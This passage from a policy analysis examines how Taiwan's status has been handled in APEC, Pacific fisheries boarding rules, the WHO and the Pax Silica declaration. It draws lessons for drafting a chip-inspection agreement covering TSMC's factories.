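Taiwan's participation in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) depends more on the host. Taiwan has taken part since 1991 as "Chinese Taipei" but does not send its president to summits because Beijing objects, according to EFE's *Taiwán pide a China garantizar su participación segura y en igualdad* (2025). It boycotted a 2001 summit in China after a disagreement over whom it could send, according to Jurnalul's *China respinge îngrijorările Taiwanului privind siguranța găzduirii APEC în 2026* (2025).

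China hosted APEC again in 2026. It had given a written guarantee in 2024 that all delegates would be safe and free to enter and leave, but Taipei also wanted a written promise of equal treatment. On 11 November Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that "Chinese Taipei may attend meetings" if it followed APEC practice and the one-China principle (The Straits Times, *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy*, 2026). Taipei argued that equal participation was standard APEC practice and had nothing to do with the one-China principle. Later that day China's Foreign Ministry made the same offer, but to the "Taiwan region" instead of "Chinese Taipei" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an ‘equal basis’*, 2026).

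China also sent the summit invitation by email instead of having an official deliver it. Taiwan's envoy, Stan Shih, who founded the computer maker Acer, went anyway. His delegation said he had spoken with the leaders of 13 countries on the first day, according to Soha's *Nhân vật sừng sỏ xuất hiện tại APEC* (2026).

Taiwan has kept its place in APEC for 35 years, but a hostile host can make attendance unpleasant and present it as acceptance of Beijing's terms. Most Taiwanese reject those terms. In an official poll that UDN reported in December 2025, 73.1% of respondents disagreed that Taiwan could take part only as "Chinese Taipei" under the one-China principle, and 12.8% agreed.

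### Who may board a Taiwanese fishing boat

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna and other migratory fish, is a closer comparison because its rules include inspection. Its 2000 convention allows a "fishing entity" to accept the rules by delivering a written instrument to New Zealand, which keeps the convention's documents. Taiwan did this as Chinese Taipei. It takes part in the commission's decisions and can take disputes to binding arbitration, so it has more rights than MIRI's draft would give a non-party.

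China abstained when negotiators adopted the convention, and joined in 2004. Taiwan's president throughout that period was Chen Shui-bian of the DPP, whom Beijing distrusted. Beijing can therefore tolerate such wording even when it distrusts the government in Taipei, at least where it cannot block the text alone.

WCPFC members can register patrol vessels whose officers may board other members' fishing boats on the high seas. StratNews Global's *China Showcases Coast Guard Power To Enable Pacific Patrols*, a Reuters report, states that officers need permission from a boat's home government for each boarding. But the rules seem to require only notice, since under WCPFC's *CMM 2025-07 20 (d)* an inspecting vessel must begin notifying the fishing boat's authorities before it boards. WCPFC's *CMM 2006-08 07*, from an earlier version of the rules, calls for members to show that their own law requires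 their boats to accept authorised inspectors.

WCPFC's *CMM 2025-07 06* sets a further condition for Taiwan, applying the boarding procedures between a state and a fishing entity only if the state has notified the commission. WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection* page, last updated in June 2025, lists notifications from New Zealand, the Cook Islands, the United States, Japan, France, Australia and Canada. It lists none from China, although China registered 26 coast guard vessels for inspections in 2024.

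The rule and the list imply that Chinese and Taiwanese officers have no right under the commission's rules to board each other's fishing boats, though the commission does not appear to have decided the point. A Pacific fisheries official told Reuters that a Chinese attempt to board a Taiwanese boat could be "very complicated" diplomatically.

Beijing could perhaps change the position by sending a letter of notice, because the rule requires notice only from the state, though Taipei has answered nearly every notification with a statement of its own, and WCPFC (2008) described the first case as "reciprocal". If Beijing sent the letter, the procedures would apply "in their entirety", which would let Taiwan's coast guard board Chinese boats as well. Beijing would then be accepting Taiwanese officers as the agents of a separate authority, which may be why it has not sent the letter.

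Australia gave a similar notice to the South Pacific's fisheries body in May 2024, two weeks after China registered 26 vessels there, according to SeafoodSource's *Australia to step up fishing patrols near Taiwan*. Taiwan's instructions to its officers (Coast Guard Administration, 2018) cover only boats from countries that have agreed to apply the procedures with the "Republic of China". The commission's documents use "Chinese Taipei", but the difference in names has not prevented the inspections.

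Taiwan's reaction to a boarding depends on the authority behind it. After New Zealand's navy inspected a Taiwanese boat, Taiwan's fisheries agency called the reporting of the results normal practice and said its boats had to accept such inspections (FiskerForum's *Taiwanese fishing vessels accept NZs high seas boarding and inspection*). In June 2026 China sent coast guard ships to waters off Taiwan's east coast for what it called a law-enforcement operation, and Taipei then told Taiwanese ships there to ignore any Chinese boarding demands (Baird Maritime's *Do not comply Taiwan instructs ships to reject Chinese inspections*). Taipei had accepted the procedure New Zealand was using, but China was acting as though it governed the waters.

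A chip agreement could copy the fisheries rule and allow a country's inspectors into Taiwan only after that country had given notice and Taipei had replied. This would keep Chinese inspectors out unless Beijing and Taipei both acted, and the text would not have to single out China.

### How Taiwan lost ground at the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) has dealt with Taiwan largely on Beijing's terms. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, WHO experts went to the island only after Beijing agreed. In May 2005, the WHO's secretariat signed a memorandum with Beijing on technical contacts with Taiwan. Neither side published it, and Taipei was not a party to it. According to guidance that later leaked, WHO staff had to go through China's health ministry to invite a Taiwanese expert or visit the island.

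Relations with Beijing improved after Ma Ying-jeou became Taiwan's president in 2008. From 2009 to 2016 Taiwan attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer under the name "Chinese Taipei", but the WHO's director-general had to send a new invitation each year. The 2016 invitation, sent after Taiwan elected a president who did not accept the 1992 Consensus, cited Resolution 2758. Taiwan received no invitation in 2017.

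Even while Taiwan's delegates attended the World Health Assembly under a name they had accepted, WHO officials used a name in their files that described the island as part of China. In 2011 a Taiwanese legislator released an internal WHO instruction from September 2010 for staff to call it "Taiwan, Province of China".

The label also affected statistics. In early 2020, the WHO's daily reports included Taiwan's coronavirus cases in China's total. If a chip-inspection body likewise included TSMC's output in China's total, its annual reports would repeat Beijing's claim, and the chips would appear to count against China's allowance.

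### Pax Silica and the joint statement

The United States avoided these problems in the Pax Silica declaration, which Taiwan endorsed in a joint statement instead of signing. The State Department's website lists 25 signatories and describes Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant", according to Voice of America.

In December 2025, a reporter asked Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, about Taiwan's full participation in the group. Helberg said that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei, and he asked for "a little bit of room" for sensitive bilateral conversations (Focus Taiwan). Taiwan has since taken part in other ways, such as sending its deputy minister of digital affairs to the group's summit in June 2026 (Focus Taiwan 2026). According to the Stimson Center, American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later.

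Taiwan was again absent when the United States and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Beijing criticised "exclusive groupings", but its remarks quoted in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) do not mention Taiwan's status.

This approach needs no approval from Beijing, but it would be harder to use for inspections. The joint statement supports a set of principles and doesn't give anyone access to a factory. An inspection agreement would need binding terms on entry, immunity and secrecy, so it would look much more official than the statement does.

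### What separates these cases

| Case | Who controls access | Must Beijing approve again? | Name | Who holds the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | The members, when Taiwan joined | No | Separate customs territory | The WTO, which publishes them |
| APEC | The host, for each summit | In effect, when China hosts | Chinese Taipei | The parties to a 1991 memorandum, who disagree about what it requires |
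| Pacific fisheries | Taipei and each inspecting state | No | Chinese Taipei, a fishing entity | New Zealand and the commission |
| WHO | The director-general, in practice with Beijing's approval | Yes, each year | Chinese Taipei in the assembly, "Province of China" in staff papers | The WHO and Beijing |
| Pax Silica | Washington and Taipei | No | Taiwan | Washington and Taipei |

The name seems to matter less than the need for repeated approval. Taiwan used "Chinese Taipei" in both the fisheries commission and the WHO, but the 2016 change of government in Taipei ended its invitations to the WHO without affecting its seats in the fisheries commission or the WTO. Beijing may care less about the fisheries commission than about the WHO's more visible assembly, and five cases can't rule that out. But the difference is what one would expect if Beijing uses approval as leverage whenever it can.

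Whether Taipei holds a signed agreement also matters. Beijing and the WHO agreed terms without Taipei, so Taipei had no signed text to appeal to. The IAEA's inspections, by contrast, are based on agreements that Taipei signed, and they need no new approval from Beijing. However, the agency's label for Taiwan favours Beijing.

### Applying the tests to TSMC

An agreement that described the factories as being on Chinese territory would do badly on all four points. Beijing would expect inspectors to request access from it, and every report would use its label. A non-prejudice clause would not help much, because inspectors who regularly asked Beijing for permission would still be treating it as the responsible government.

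If the agreement named Taiwan as a separate party, Taipei would gain the most, but Beijing would refuse to sign. In a weaker version, modeled on the fisheries convention, Taiwan would join as a "chip-producing entity" and accept the rules in an annex. Beijing would still be hard to persuade, because it could block the text in a bilateral negotiation with Washington. In 2000 it was one of many governments negotiating the fisheries convention and could only abstain.

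Leaving Taiwan out of the agreement's text protects all three governments' positions only if everyone else who writes about the inspections also leaves it out. The WHO's internal instruction shows how staff papers can introduce a label for Taiwan. The agreement should therefore require every form, database and report to identify plants only by name and address. It should also keep TSMC's figures out of either country's territorial total, perhaps by counting chips according to the company that ordered them.

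Third-party monitoring would share some of the WHO's exposure to pressure from Beijing. Under MIRI's draft, Beijing could use its say over the inspecting body's budget and leadership to demand a new label for Taiwan or a new procedure for contacting Taipei. The body and Taipei could reduce this risk by publishing the letters that grant access and each keeping a signed copy. Access should continue until Taipei withdraws it or both the US and China vote to end it, so that it doesn't depend on Beijing agreeing to renew it.

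American monitoring does better on these tests. Taipei would grant access, Beijing would not have to approve it, and AIT and TECRO would hold the documents and use their usual names. The most likely way for Beijing to strengthen its claim would be through the report Washington sent it. Chinese officials might ask for the heading "Taiwan, China", and an American negotiator eager to save the agreement might see this as a minor concession. Taipei should therefore have the right to approve the heading as well as the figures.

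### Whether Beijing would cite the arrangement anyway

A sceptic could reply that none of this drafting matters, because Beijing will cite any arrangement as support for its claim. There is plenty of evidence for that prediction. Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan, but Beijing has used it for decades to keep Taiwan out of international bodies. It also objects to small things. At a Pacific leaders' summit in Palau in August 2026, the hosts seated the envoys from Beijing and Taipei in the same row but in separate blocks. China's envoy called the presence of Taiwanese officials "very inappropriate" and said there would "always be consequences" (Graham-McLay, 2026, *China warns of 'consequences' for Taiwan*).

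No clause can stop Beijing from claiming authority over the inspections, but such claims do more damage when other people have to act on them. If Beijing announced that inspectors had entered "China's Taiwan" with its approval, Taipei could publish its own letter admitting them. But Taipei could not rebut the claim if the inspectors had first applied to Beijing, as WHO staff did.

Even a good clause on Taiwan's status would not protect Taipei from pressure. Beijing could threaten to leave the agreement unless the inspecting body changed its label for Taiwan, and Washington might accept the change to keep the chip count. Governments that already endorse the one-China principle might also repeat Beijing's account without checking it. Washington would be more likely to give way as it came to depend on the agreement, so Taipei would need the right to suspend access if the inspectors changed the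 agreed wording.

### Whether it would look like recognition of Taipei

Beijing, by contrast, would worry that an agreement between Washington and Taipei could imply that Taiwan is a state, because immunities and rights of entry are common in treaties between states. Blick's *La Chine se sent menacée par l'accord USA-Taïwan* reported that when Beijing objected to the January 2026 trade agreement, it also told Washington to respect the one-China principle "scrupulously".

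The legal basis for worrying that an inspection agreement would imply recognition of Taiwan is weak. Recognition depends on intent, and Washington has signed agreements through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) since 1979 without recognising Taiwan. The State Department also says that its support for Taiwan's participation in international forums is in line with its one-China policy (quoted in Office of Representative Young Kim, 2024). But politicians in Taipei or Congress might celebrate an inspection agreement as a step towards recognition, which would make it harder for Beijing to ignore.

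Washington could reassure Beijing with a statement like the one it made about East Germany in 1963. But if American officials declared that Taiwan was not a state, Beijing would quote them for years, and a document meant to protect Taipei would weaken its position. They could instead say that the agreement does not change American policy on recognition, an assurance like those Washington has given many times before.
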